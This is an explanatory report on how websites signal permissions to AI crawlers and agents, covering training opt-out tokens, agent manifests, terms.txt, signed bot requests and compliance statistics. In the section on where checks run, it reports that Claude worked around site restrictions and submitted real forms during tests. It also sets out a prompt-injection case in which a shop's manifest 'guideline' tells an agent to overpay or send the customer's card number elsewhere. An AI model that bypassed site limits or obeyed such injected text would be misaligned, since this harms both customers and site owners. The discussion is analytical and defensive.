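| Company | Likely result for the budget story |
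|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training |
| Google | Grounding allowed, and apparently training too |
| Microsoft | No training, but grounding allowed by default |
| OpenAI | Unclear |

Google gives its own control, Google-Extended, priority over the shared one. The newspaper would get its citations but would apparently also permit Google to train, because Google-Extended covers both uses.

OpenAI hasn't said which rule would take precedence. It gave GPTBot its own name to let sites decide about training, so the two rules arguably conflict even though GPTBot's rule concerns fetching and the token concerns use. Sasson advises owners to keep the rules consistent until OpenAI settles the question.

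Microsoft adds the principle that a tag or header on a single page overrides robots.txt. If the budget story carried a tag allowing training, Microsoft would follow the tag, whereas the refusal would prevail under Keller and Thomson's default rule. Both approaches are defensible, because a specific instruction is more likely to be deliberate and a rule that favors refusal does less damage when somebody has made a mistake.

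The rule that refusal wins also works only for signals a company reads. If the freelancer's photograph carries an embedded refusal but sits in a folder where the newspaper allows training, a company that checks only robots.txt will miss the refusal.

Contracts can override all of these signals, sometimes to the site owner's surprise. Technical SEO News, which published Sasson's article, reported that Meta's new commercial terms let it train AI on the site of any business that uses its products. A publisher that accepted those terms in order to advertise could weaken its own refusal to allow AI training.

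### A standard before formal approval

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. Kelley's draft has no more formal standing than the others, but Cooper thinks it may become the de facto way to refuse training because the four largest search and AI providers back it.

Site owners have little reason to wait for the IETF. Adding the group takes two lines, and it could work at four companies instead of one. As more sites add it, other AI companies will find it harder to claim they don't know what publishers want, and reading it will take them little extra work because their parsers can already handle the format. Robots.txt spread this way, and most robots were using it decades before the IETF approved it.

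European policy adds some pressure for a shared signal. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to following machine-readable preferences, and Google describes the token as consistent with that code. A single widely used signal helps these companies show that they are keeping their commitment.

The Mississippi Valley states likewise adopted the octagonal stop sign in 1923, 12 years before the first MUTCD, but they were the authorities that put up the signs. The companies whose crawlers are supposed to obey the training token chose it themselves, somewhat as if the largest car makers had announced which stop signs their cars would recognize. Those companies are more likely to obey the token because they agreed to its terms in advance, but they also get to decide which wishes a site owner can express in a form they'll recognize.

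The working group could still adopt Kelley's draft or fold it into the attachment draft. It could also add tokens for search and AI use, because the draft describes a general method with one token for each purpose. If the group chose a different format, companies would probably have to read both formats for years, and site owners would have to keep both up to date.

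## Agents that act for a user, and the manifests written for them

The shared training token covers what companies do with the pages they crawl, but not visits that a person's request triggers. Companies disagree about whether a rule written for crawlers applies when, for example, a subscriber asks an assistant about the school budget and the assistant opens one article.

RFC 9309 doesn't settle whether robots.txt applies to an agent acting for a user. It covers "automatic clients known as crawlers" and has no separate category for a program that a person has sent to one page. The 1994 robots.txt document was narrower, because it described robots as programs that move through many pages by following links. An assistant that opens a single article doesn't fit that description, but an agent that follows links through a shop's catalog comes much closer, even if a customer told it to.

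Drivers could have the same argument about whether a "no trucks" sign applies to a large pickup, but a vehicle code can define a truck by its weight. On the web, each company decides whether its own program counts as a crawler.

### What the companies promise

| Company | Program | Stated policy on robots.txt rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | They "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent and other user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignores them |
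| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores them |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows them |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Unclear for live visits |

Until December 9, 2025, OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt tags to ChatGPT-User as well as to its two crawlers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, published in August 2025, describes a test in which ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when a rule disallowed it. PPC Land takes the new wording, "may not apply", to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file. The wording is weaker than that, but site owners can't predict from it whether the program will follow their rules.

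About a quarter of the news publishers that IPTC tracks still block ChatGPT-User in robots.txt. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, OAI-SearchBot, not ChatGPT-User, determines whether a site appears in ChatGPT's search results. Any publishers that also block OAI-SearchBot lose their place in those results and may still get live visits from ChatGPT-User.

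Google defines a crawler as a program that automatically discovers and scans websites, and says a fetcher typically makes a single request on a user's behalf. The fetcher for NotebookLM, a research tool whose users supply the addresses themselves, fits that definition. Google-Agent navigates from page to page and performs actions, so the definition describes it poorly. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* reports that Google still added it to its list of user-triggered fetchers on March 20, 2026. Perplexity's policy, quoted in Can AI See It's *Perplexity-User*, gives the same reason as Google's in almost the same words.

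Anthropic promises that Claude-User will follow robots.txt, so a site that disallows it can keep Claude from retrieving its pages to answer a question. The promise covers Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers. For Claude-Agent, the name used by browsers that Anthropic hosts and Claude operates, the company refers site owners to a different page. These browsers serve Claude Duet, a personal agent now in preview. *Duet is a polite agent* (Loosemore, 2026) welcomes Duet's use of "claude-agent" in its user-agent header. This usefully lets a site recognize the agent, but identifying an agent does not commit a company to obeying robots.txt.

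Microsoft is harder to classify. Fox's *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (2026) lists Copilot among the services that build answers from a search index. For those answers, Microsoft's grounding settings and a site owner's rules for Bingbot matter more than any policy on live visits.

### Whose visit is it?

The argument for letting a user's agent ignore robots.txt is that the agent stands in for the user's browser. A reader who types in an article's address gets the page whatever robots.txt contains, so it seems odd to refuse the same reader for using an assistant. The argument is most convincing for a service like Google Read Aloud, which fetches a page and reads it out. Blocking it would mostly shut out people who have trouble reading a screen.

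Publishers can reply that an agent often replaces the visit. PPC Land writes that "the agent visits the pages; the user does not", so nobody sees the advertisements. A Pew Research Center study cited in *terms.txt* gives some indirect evidence that people stop at the answer. In March 2025, the 900 American adults in the study clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 percent when it didn't. Pew didn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and a search summary isn't an agent, but the newspaper would have the same problem with both.

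Agents also make it easy to visit many sites. *terms.txt* gives the example of an agent that compares twenty retailers and buys from one. The other nineteen have served pages to a machine that bought nothing from them. A person could also visit twenty shops, but few people would do so for a small purchase such as a kettle.

The claim that "a user asked for it" also gets weaker as agents need less supervision. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes an agent that handles its user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups, and messages the user when something needs their attention. If such an agent opens a page because of an instruction given three weeks ago, the user triggered the visit in some sense but may not know it happened.

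The browser argument therefore seems right when an agent fetches one page that a person is waiting to read, but fairly weak when it carries out a long task that nobody is watching. A rule in robots.txt can't distinguish these cases, because one product token can cover both. The disagreement also affects statistics on compliance. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for managing AI traffic, counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy.

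Robots.txt was a response to overloaded servers and unwanted side effects, which a program can cause no matter who sent it. A shopping agent causes side effects on purpose, because its job is to place orders. Shops have an interest in how it does this, and Amazon has already sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. But a site can't use robots.txt to let a program read a page while asking it not to press a button there.

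### Rules for buttons and forms

An agent manifest is a file in which a site tells AI agents which actions they may take and on what conditions. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose one called agent-permissions.json. They argue that sites now block all agents partly because sites have no standard way to state which behavior they would accept. With a manifest, a site could allow agents that follow its rules and focus on blocking the rest.

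A site's manifest sits at /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, in a directory that web standards reserve for files of this kind. A page can also link to its own manifest, which overrides the site-wide one. The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's specification, *agent-permissions.json*, describes the format as still a work in progress.

Most of the file consists of "resource rules", which govern what an agent may do to parts of a page. Each rule allows or forbids an action, given as a verb such as "click_element" or "submit_form". The rule also has a CSS selector, a pattern that identifies the parts of the page it covers, such as a button or a box. It can set conditions too, such as a rate limit, certain hours of the day or human confirmation. Setting a separate field, "strict", to true forbids any action that no rule mentions.

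Some behavior doesn't correspond to a single button, so the file can also contain "action guidelines" in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending unsolicited messages. Finally, it can point to an API, an interface built for software. Marro and colleagues want agents to use an API instead of the web page whenever one exists.

Suppose a shop wants agents to search its catalog and compare prices. It requires a human to confirm any purchase, and it doesn't want agents creating accounts. Its file might look like this:

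```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": true,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 120, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "set_input_value", "selector": "#search input",
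      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": ".add-to-cart",
      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "set_input_value", "selector": "#checkout input",
      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
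    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Create a customer account." }
  ]
}
```

A customer asks an agent to find a kettle for under $40 and buy it. Before each step, the software that connects the agent to its browser looks for a matching rule:

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for "kettle" | Allowed |
| Open six product pages | Allowed, up to 120 links an hour |
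| Fill in the sign-up form | Blocked, because no rule allows it and "strict" is true |
| Type the delivery address at checkout | Allowed |
| Tick "create an account for me" at checkout | Allowed by the resource rules, forbidden by the guideline |
| Press the "Buy" button | Waits until a human confirms |

When the software blocks a step, the attempt never reaches the page, so the shop's server doesn't send a refusal and the shop may never learn that an agent tried to sign up.

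The checkbox shows why the shop needs the guideline. The resource rules let the agent fill in anything in the checkout form, including the checkbox. The shop could add a narrower rule to stop the agent from ticking the box, because the more specific selector takes priority. But it would have to think of the box when writing the rules, and again whenever someone redesigned the checkout.

If the shop had set "strict" to false, an agent could place the order without anyone confirming it. The rule for the "Buy" button covers only clicking it, and the agent could instead submit the checkout form directly, which is a different verb with no rule against it. The drawback of the strict setting is that the shop has to list every harmless action. This file omits "scroll_page", so an agent that obeys it can't scroll down the list of kettles.

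The specification also doesn't define what counts as confirmation. An agent's developer could argue that the customer's "buy it" at the start was enough, but the shop presumably wants someone to look at the final price. The shop can't check whether anyone did, because its server receives an ordinary order either way.

The manifest's rate limit can slow a single agent, but it applies to each running copy separately, so it does little to limit their combined traffic. If 500 customers each send an agent, together the agents may follow 60,000 links an hour without any of them breaking the rule.

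An error in the file could also undo the shop's rules. If the file doesn't fit the required format, an agent should treat it as missing and fall back on its own safety policy, which might well permit signing up. Marro and colleagues expect older agents to skip fields that later versions add, as robots.txt parsers skip lines they don't recognize. But the schema published by the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group rejects any field or verb it doesn't list, so one new verb could make an older agent discard the whole file. This looks like an oversight that the group could easily fix.

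Marro and colleagues don't expect every site to want a manifest. A shop or booking service earns money when an agent completes a task, but a site funded by advertising can lose money even when the agent follows every rule in the manifest.

### Terms for paths and purposes

The September 2026 proposal for terms.txt is aimed more at sites like the newspaper. The file sits at /.well-known/terms.txt, and it sets terms for each path and purpose. The purposes are search, agent, AI training, archiving and research. For each one, the owner can allow access, refuse it or name a price. The newspaper could write this for its paid archive:

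```
Path: /archive/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: agent     allow  use=reference  delegation=read:archive
Purpose: train-ai  deny
```

A subscriber's assistant would first read the file, then request an article, stating its purpose ("agent") and how it intends to use the text ("reference"). The request would carry a cryptographic signature from the company that runs the assistant and a delegation token issued by the subscriber's identity provider. The token shows that the assistant is acting for someone with access to the archive, without revealing who. It works only for that company's agent, so another company couldn't use a stolen copy.

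This solves a problem that robots.txt can't, since the newspaper could admit its subscribers' assistants and refuse everyone else's. With agent-permissions.json, the agent's own software applies the rules. Under terms.txt, the newspaper's server does, and it answers a request it won't accept with a status code:

| Code | Meaning under terms.txt |
|---|---|
| 401 | The signature is invalid, expired or already used |
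| 402 | The page costs money, with the price and terms attached |
| 403 | The terms refuse this purpose, or the path requires a signature and the request has none |

When the server delivers a page, it adds a signed receipt that records the declared purpose. The newspaper could later compare the receipts with what the company's products do. If an operator declared "reference" and its assistant then reproduced whole articles, the newspaper would have evidence that the declaration was false. *terms.txt* acknowledges that the server can't detect a false declaration in advance, and that nothing in the exchange prevents the company from training on a page once it has it.

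The owner sets the prices. The sample file in the proposal charges 0.2 cents per request for training, so a company could collect 50,000 articles for $100. The newspaper would probably want to set a different price.

The shop would get less out of terms.txt. It could allow agents on its product pages and refuse them on its sign-up page. But its human customers use ordinary browsers, which don't sign their requests, so the sign-up page would have to stay open to unsigned visitors. Agents that didn't sign could use the page too, so the refusal would stop only those that identified themselves. The file also has no field for human confirmation. A delegation token could show that the customer had authorized the agent to place orders in general, but not that the customer had agreed to pay $38 for this kettle.

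### Other proposals, and files that only describe

Neither format is an approved internet standard, and the IETF's AI Preferences group is working on the use of content, not on what agents may click. Individuals have submitted their own drafts. In *IntentWeb AgentManifest*, Jernalczyk (2026) proposes a file at /.well-known/agent.json that lists what a site can do for an agent and how to reach each function, for example through a web page, an API or a hosted checkout. The draft has experimental status and no IETF consensus. Under it, an agent that finds no manifest should browse normally but shouldn't assume that an unlisted action is safe. Robots.txt leaves each operator to decide how to treat actions that a site doesn't mention.

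OpenTerms, which its developers present in *Machine-Readable Permissions for Web-Interacting Agents*, covers a wider range of permissions in a single file, openterms.json. A site can use the file to state whether agents may read its content, make purchases or train models, and to attach conditions such as written consent. The agent's software keeps a cryptographic receipt of each check, which an operator could later use to show that the agent had checked the file.

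A site owner who adopted several of these would again have to keep them consistent. The shop's ban on new accounts might end up in three files, worded differently in each.

Files that describe a service but set no rules are easy to confuse with manifests. The best known is llms.txt, a short guide to a site's most useful pages, written for language models to read easily. Marro and colleagues compare it to a curated table of contents. An agent that ignored it would waste some effort but wouldn't break any rule. Agent cards are similar. In Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents work with each other, a card describes what an agent can do and how to contact it. Another kind of card, proposed alongside the work on signed requests, gives a site information about a visiting agent, such as who runs it and its expected request rate.

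llms.txt is like a guide sign, such as one that gives the distance to the next town. A guide sign contains no instruction that drivers could disobey, and similarly, a site owner who publishes only llms.txt hasn't refused anything.

### Where the checks would run

A developer can make an agent follow rules through the model, the browser software or the servers of the company that runs the agent. The choice affects which rules the agent can follow reliably.

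Only the model can follow a rule like "don't create a customer account", because it has to recognize that ticking a box at checkout may create one. Marro and colleagues' reference software adds the guidelines to the model's prompt, which they acknowledge can't guarantee compliance. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use.

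Putting a website's text into the prompt also creates a security problem. A dishonest shop could write a "guideline" instructing the agent to pick the most expensive kettle, or to enter the customer's card number somewhere else. This attack, called prompt injection, already works through ordinary web pages. Marro and colleagues therefore recommend treating a manifest as untrusted input and limiting which parts of it can influence important actions. That seems necessary, but it means an agent has to judge which of a site's stated rules are genuine.

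The browser software is much more dependable for the rules it can read. It checks the manifest before it passes on a click, so it blocks forbidden clicks whatever the model outputs. But it can read only verbs and selectors. If the shop renamed its "Buy" button in a redesign and forgot to update the manifest, the confirmation rule would no longer match anything. Agents would then be unable to buy under the strict setting, but could buy without asking under the lenient one.

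Agents such as Google-Agent and Claude-Agent use browsers that run on their companies' servers, so each company could apply manifests for all its users at once, and users couldn't switch the check off. Somebody who runs an agent on a home computer can change its code to remove the check. Marro and colleagues accept this, but expect most people to leave the check on if the popular tools for building agents include it by default. This is plausible, since robots.txt spread among crawlers in roughly this way. But it depends on a few companies and software projects deciding to include the check, and website owners can't influence that decision by publishing better manifests.

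No known published test examines whether AI agents follow either manifest. Marro and colleagues released a Python library that reads the file and a tool that generates one for a site, which shows that developers could support the format without much work, but they didn't give agents a task and count violations. The tests of terms.txt concern the server. A prototype of about 600 lines passed 24 checks, such as rejecting a copied request, and added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request. The measurements come from a single machine, not from real traffic.

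It wouldn't be hard to test whether agents obey the manifest. Researchers could build the kettle shop, send the same agents to it with and without the manifest, and count the accounts they created and the orders they placed without confirmation. Some tasks would need to give agents a reason to disobey, such as a discount only for account holders, because an agent with no reason to sign up will appear obedient even if it never read the file.

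*terms.txt* proposes a way to test whether its design affects companies. If sites publish terms and issue receipts for a year and see no change in how operators behave, the idea has failed. The proposal dates from September 2026, so nobody could report that result before the autumn of 2027.

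## Identifying the machine and refusing it

Many permission signals depend on who the visitor is. The newspaper's robots.txt can admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot, and a terms.txt file could admit only assistants belonging to the newspaper's subscribers. But if a program can give any name, the rule keeps out GPTBot when it identifies itself correctly and lets in a program that falsely identifies itself as Googlebot. A traffic camera would have the same problem if drivers could make up their own number plates.

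Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, cite a Wikimedia figure that bots make up about 35 percent of traffic and a Cloudflare figure of more than 50 percent. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, and the sites on its network may not be typical.

### Names and addresses

The user-agent header is the weakest form of identification. It is easy to fake, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that it also has to do two jobs. An agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, while also letting the site know that it isn't an ordinary browser.

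Copied names also hurt honest operators, because a site may punish a well-behaved crawler for what an impostor did under its name (Nottingham, 2026, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*). At a meeting in Madrid in July 2025, Google's representative said the company didn't want other bots to damage its crawler's reputation (IETF minutes, 2025).

Network addresses are better evidence. A site can compare an address with a company's published ranges. It can also do a reverse lookup, which finds the hostname registered for the address, and then check that the hostname leads back to the same address. That last check is necessary because whoever controls an address can register a misleading hostname for it, but can't make Google's domain, for example, point back to it.

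These checks work best for companies that own their addresses. Many operators rent servers from cloud providers, so an address may belong to one company today and another next month. A small operator that changes providers loses the reputation of its old addresses. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge.

Sites have trouble keeping up with the bots they try to identify. At the Madrid meeting, Chris Needham of the BBC complained that few bots publish their IP addresses and that many run on the same cloud services. Vercel, a hosting company that sells bot protection, reported that it could verify more than 100 bots but had to maintain a library of methods to do it.

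### How a bot signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a bot attach a cryptographic signature to each request. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the current draft. Suppose a company at assistant.example runs the assistant that the newspaper's subscriber uses:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own domain, at /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory.
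2. When the subscriber asks about the school budget, the company's software uses the private key to sign parts of its request for the article.
3. The newspaper's server reads in the request where to find the public key. It fetches the key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key and makes sure it hasn't expired.

The signed request looks roughly like this, with the key and signature shortened:

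```
GET /news/budget HTTP/1.1
Host: newspaper.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796464860;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0...:
```

This signature covers the newspaper's domain ("@authority") and the path of the article, and it expires after 60 seconds. The path is optional, but if the company left it out, anyone who saw the request could reuse the signature for any page on the newspaper's site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

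The newspaper recognizes the company by the web address where it publishes its keys, not by a particular key. The company can therefore replace its keys regularly without losing its reputation. If somebody steals a key, the company can only remove it from the published list, and sites will keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the list expire.

A valid signature proves less than a number plate does. It shows only that someone with a key published at assistant.example signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the assistant, whether they are honest or whether the newspaper has given them permission. An operator with a bad record can abandon one web address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

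The signature also doesn't show what kind of software sent the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an AI agent's authenticated identity. At least one Cloudflare engineer has also doubted that the scheme is secure enough. In October 2025, Patton (2025) asked the IETF's HTTP group for feedback on a way to tie each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it.

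Most requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major insist that a site can learn nothing from a missing signature, because the visitor could be a person, a harmless bot that hasn't adopted the protocol or a bot hiding its identity. The newspaper can refuse the request and ask for a signature, but an ordinary browser can't supply one.

Sites can also look for clues in a visitor's behavior. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and Sheffey, 2026) describes a classifier trained on how visitors' software connects to a site and how visitors act on the page. It distinguished six agent systems from people and from older crawlers with 100 percent accuracy. That is impressive for a method that doesn't need visitors to cooperate, but real sites also see unfamiliar agents and unusual browsers. On a site with a million human visits a day, a classifier with an error rate of one in a thousand would misjudge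 1,000 of them.

### Adoption ahead of the standard

Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025. At the Madrid meeting two months later, 120 participants agreed that the IETF was the right place for the work and one disagreed. The IETF formed a working group that October. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers crawlers and agents that act for users. It excludes identifying those users, assigning reputations to particular bots and detecting bots that don't take part.

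The group had planned to submit an authentication standard for approval by April 2026. It is well behind schedule, having adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page.

Companies started using the protocol anyway. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as do the browsers in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel and Shopify have added support for the protocol. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare on shopping protocols that use the same method.

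Google calls its implementation experimental and signs only some requests. It advises sites to keep relying on addresses and reverse lookups, with signatures as a supplement. That seems sensible while so few visitors sign, but sites then have to maintain both systems.

### Refusing, slowing down and charging

Once the newspaper knows who is visiting, it can refuse the request, either on its own server or through a network such as Cloudflare's.

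The newspaper could instead slow the bot down. If the bot sends too many requests, the server can respond with HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests", and refuse more until the bot has waited. If the bot signs its requests, the server can count them by operator, even if the operator uses hundreds of addresses.

Cloudflare plans to grade how bots respond to such limits. It already keeps a list of "verified bots" whose operators have identified themselves and promised to behave, and it removed Perplexity's crawler from the list in 2025. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new system that monitors whether each listed bot follows robots.txt and slows down after a 429 response. Cloudflare intends to publish the resulting "trust band" for each bot, and later to let customers set the level below which they treat a bot differently. It compares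 verification to a driver's license, which doesn't show whether somebody will drive responsibly. The system is already running internally, but Cloudflare hasn't given a launch date for customers.

A site can also charge crawlers for access. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which is based on HTTP status 402 ("Payment Required"). Site owners can let a crawler in free, charge it or block it (PPC Land, *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access*).

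Suppose the newspaper charges one cent. A crawler that requests the budget story without offering to pay gets a 402 reply with the price. It can then repeat the request with a header that accepts it. A crawler can also state the most it will pay. If the offer is high enough, Cloudflare delivers the article and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the publisher, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl*. Without signatures, an operator could run up charges in somebody else's name.

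The owner sets one price per zone, usually a whole domain, as Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?* explains. A short notice about a road closure therefore costs a crawler as much as a six-month investigation. In August 2025, Cloudflare let all its paying customers write their own 402 replies, which could include a licensing contact for the crawler's operator. These replies don't collect money themselves.

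A login is the remaining option, but it identifies only an account. If the subscriber gives the assistant a password, the login doesn't show the newspaper which of them is using the account. The newspaper can still limit how many articles each account opens in a day, which would stop an assistant from copying the whole archive.

There is little good evidence on how much these measures reduce unwanted traffic. Needham reported that bots made 23 percent of requests to bbc.com, even though the BBC used robots.txt to block some of them. The site was serving between 10 million and 100 million pages a day to bots. That is a good reason to try something stronger than robots.txt, but the figure includes bots that the BBC presumably wants, such as search crawlers, and doesn't compare traffic before and after a network block. Vercel's count of bots it can verify measures what its product covers, not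 whether customers' bot traffic fell. A useful test would turn on blocking or charging at randomly chosen sites and compare their server logs with those of similar sites.

### Wrongly blocked visitors and lost anonymity

Blocking an address also blocks everyone else who uses it, possibly long after the offender has stopped using it. Nottingham observes that the people affected usually don't know why a site refused them or how to complain. A driver ticketed at a badly placed stop sign, by contrast, can contest the ticket in court.

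Signatures should reduce this problem, since a site can block one operator without blocking others at the same address. But thousands of people who use the same assistant may share one signature. If one of them abuses the newspaper's comment section, the newspaper may block the assistant for everyone. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. This is fairer to the other users, but it also lets the site recognize one person's visits. If sites received the same code for the same person, they could combine their records.

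Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie a signing key to an individual, for much the same reason. They also acknowledge that the protocol reduces anonymity, and say that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should use something else.

Some bots have good reasons to stay anonymous. At the working group's meeting in Montreal in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see, run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it a different price or block it. Eric Rescorla argued that sites need protection from heavy traffic, not a way to single out particular bots, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. His argument is convincing for heavy traffic, because a site can limit volume without knowing who is sending the requests. But limiting volume doesn't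 help a publisher that wants to admit search crawlers and refuse training crawlers, however slowly they crawl.

### The power to verify

The gatekeeper objection is that a few large networks could decide which bots can use the web. If most sites refuse unverified bots, a new search engine or a university project will need approval from companies such as Cloudflare before it can do much. Gillmor warned in Montreal that well-resourced companies might get a "fast lane" while everyone else stayed blocked. Cooper worried more about independent operators with good intentions and little money than about commercial ones, and doubted that identity was a good substitute for looking at behavior.

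Cloudflare's position gives the concern a practical basis. One of its employees co-wrote the signature draft, and the company also runs a list of verified bots, sells bot blocking to sites and handles payments from crawlers. The other author works for Google, which runs the crawler that sites would lose the most by blocking. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google, Shopify and browser makers backed another Cloudflare project, PACT, a protocol for trust in AI agents.

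The working group's commitment on this point weakened as the charter developed. An earlier version, *DRAFT Charter*, said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved charter commits the group only to taking care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". By the end of the Montreal meeting, one of the group's chairs had acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

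Defenders of signatures reply that sites already block bots, but do it badly. Address lists favor companies that own their addresses, so a small operator on rented servers may gain the most from an identity it can take to another provider. The operator can publish a key on its own domain without anyone's permission. Nottingham, who spoke for Cloudflare in Madrid, adds that some bots are very powerful compared with the sites they visit. Vercel describes itself as neutral because it verifies bots and lets customers decide which ones to admit.

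These replies answer the objection to signatures better than the objection to lists. Anybody can sign, but a signature from an unknown domain barely helps an operator if sites admit only bots on a network's list. Vercel's bot protection automatically blocks unverified bots, and a customer who switches it on may never check which bots it blocks. The networks could reduce the risk by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting operators appeal.

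Rescorla and Barnes propose a different remedy, in which a bot proves that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. Its operator first registers with an "anchor", an organization that checks operators against a published policy. The policy might require operators to have a registered company or pay $100. The bot can then show sites that it holds the anchor's endorsement, and each site can limit how often the bot uses it.

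| What a site can do | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit one bot's requests | Yes | Yes |
| Recognize bots that change address | Yes | Only as members of an approved group |
| Block one bot by name | Yes | No |
| Check whether a particular bot follows robots.txt | Yes, if it signs | No |

The Consumer Reports bot could use this system without revealing itself to the shop. But the newspaper couldn't use it to refuse GPTBot while admitting OAI-SearchBot, unless the two came through different anchors. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

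Anchors could become gatekeepers too. Bot operators would prefer to register with only a few, which would give those few a lot of influence. A large network could run its own anchor, and a bot it refused would lose access to every site that accepted only that anchor.

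## How far crawlers and agents obey

Two companies that monitor bots publish very different figures on how often bots obey robots.txt. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* puts compliance at 98.5 percent across more than 5,000 websites. TollBit counted 30 percent of AI bots' visits to its customers' sites in late 2025 as violations. Known Agents includes bots unrelated to AI, and TollBit's customers are mostly publishers, who refuse AI bots more often than other sites do.

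Both companies also have a commercial interest in whether robots.txt seems to work. Known Agents sells a service that keeps a site's robots.txt up to date, so it benefits if site owners think the file works, while TollBit sells paywalls and licensing to publishers who have decided that the file doesn't work.

### What counts as a violation

A compliance rate is the share of a bot's observed behavior that agrees with the signal, so whoever measures it has to decide which behavior to count. Suppose the newspaper's robots.txt disallows /archive/ and specifies a ten-second delay between requests. In one hour the bot makes 200 requests: 1 for robots.txt, 159 for current news and 40 for the archive.

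The archive rule allows 160 of those requests, so the compliance rate is 160 ÷ 200, or 80 percent. To measure compliance with the delay, the newspaper checks the 199 gaps between requests. If 150 of them lasted at least ten seconds, the rate is 150 ÷ 199, or about 75 percent.

If the newspaper then disallows the whole site and the bot makes the same 200 requests, only the one for robots.txt is still allowed, so the bot's compliance rate drops to 0.5 percent.

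Researchers who tested bots with a series of controlled robots.txt files found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Bots that never read the file could produce this pattern without changing their behavior, so it helps to compare each bot's behavior with what it does when the file allows everything. Part of the fall may also occur because operators lose more by obeying stricter rules, since a delay only slows a crawler down while a full refusal leaves its operator with nothing.

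Some figures measure compliance by site instead of by request. If a bot visits one site and fetches 9,999 permitted pages and one disallowed page, it complies in 99.99 percent of its requests but has broken the rules on the only site it visited.

### Checking the file and obeying it

A site can easily count how often crawlers request robots.txt, but the count is weak evidence of whether they obey it. Suppose two crawlers each make 2,000 requests to the newspaper, including three for robots.txt. Both request the file at the 0.15 percent rate that Abu-Fadel reports from ScalePost, but one stays out of the disallowed archive and the other downloads all of it.

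A test by TollBit (2025) also shows the difference between checking robots.txt and obeying it. TollBit built one-page websites, asked AI assistants about them, and logged the requests. Anthropic's Claude-User requested robots.txt before it fetched the page, as a compliant program would. But the test sites didn't refuse any bots, so the test couldn't show whether Claude-User would obey a refusal.

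A crawler that caches a site's rules can also appear to violate them for a while after they change. TollBit's *State of the Bots*, a report on the last quarter of 2024, notes that most AI developers say a change takes 24 to 72 hours to take effect. A fair count of violations would leave out the first few days after each change.

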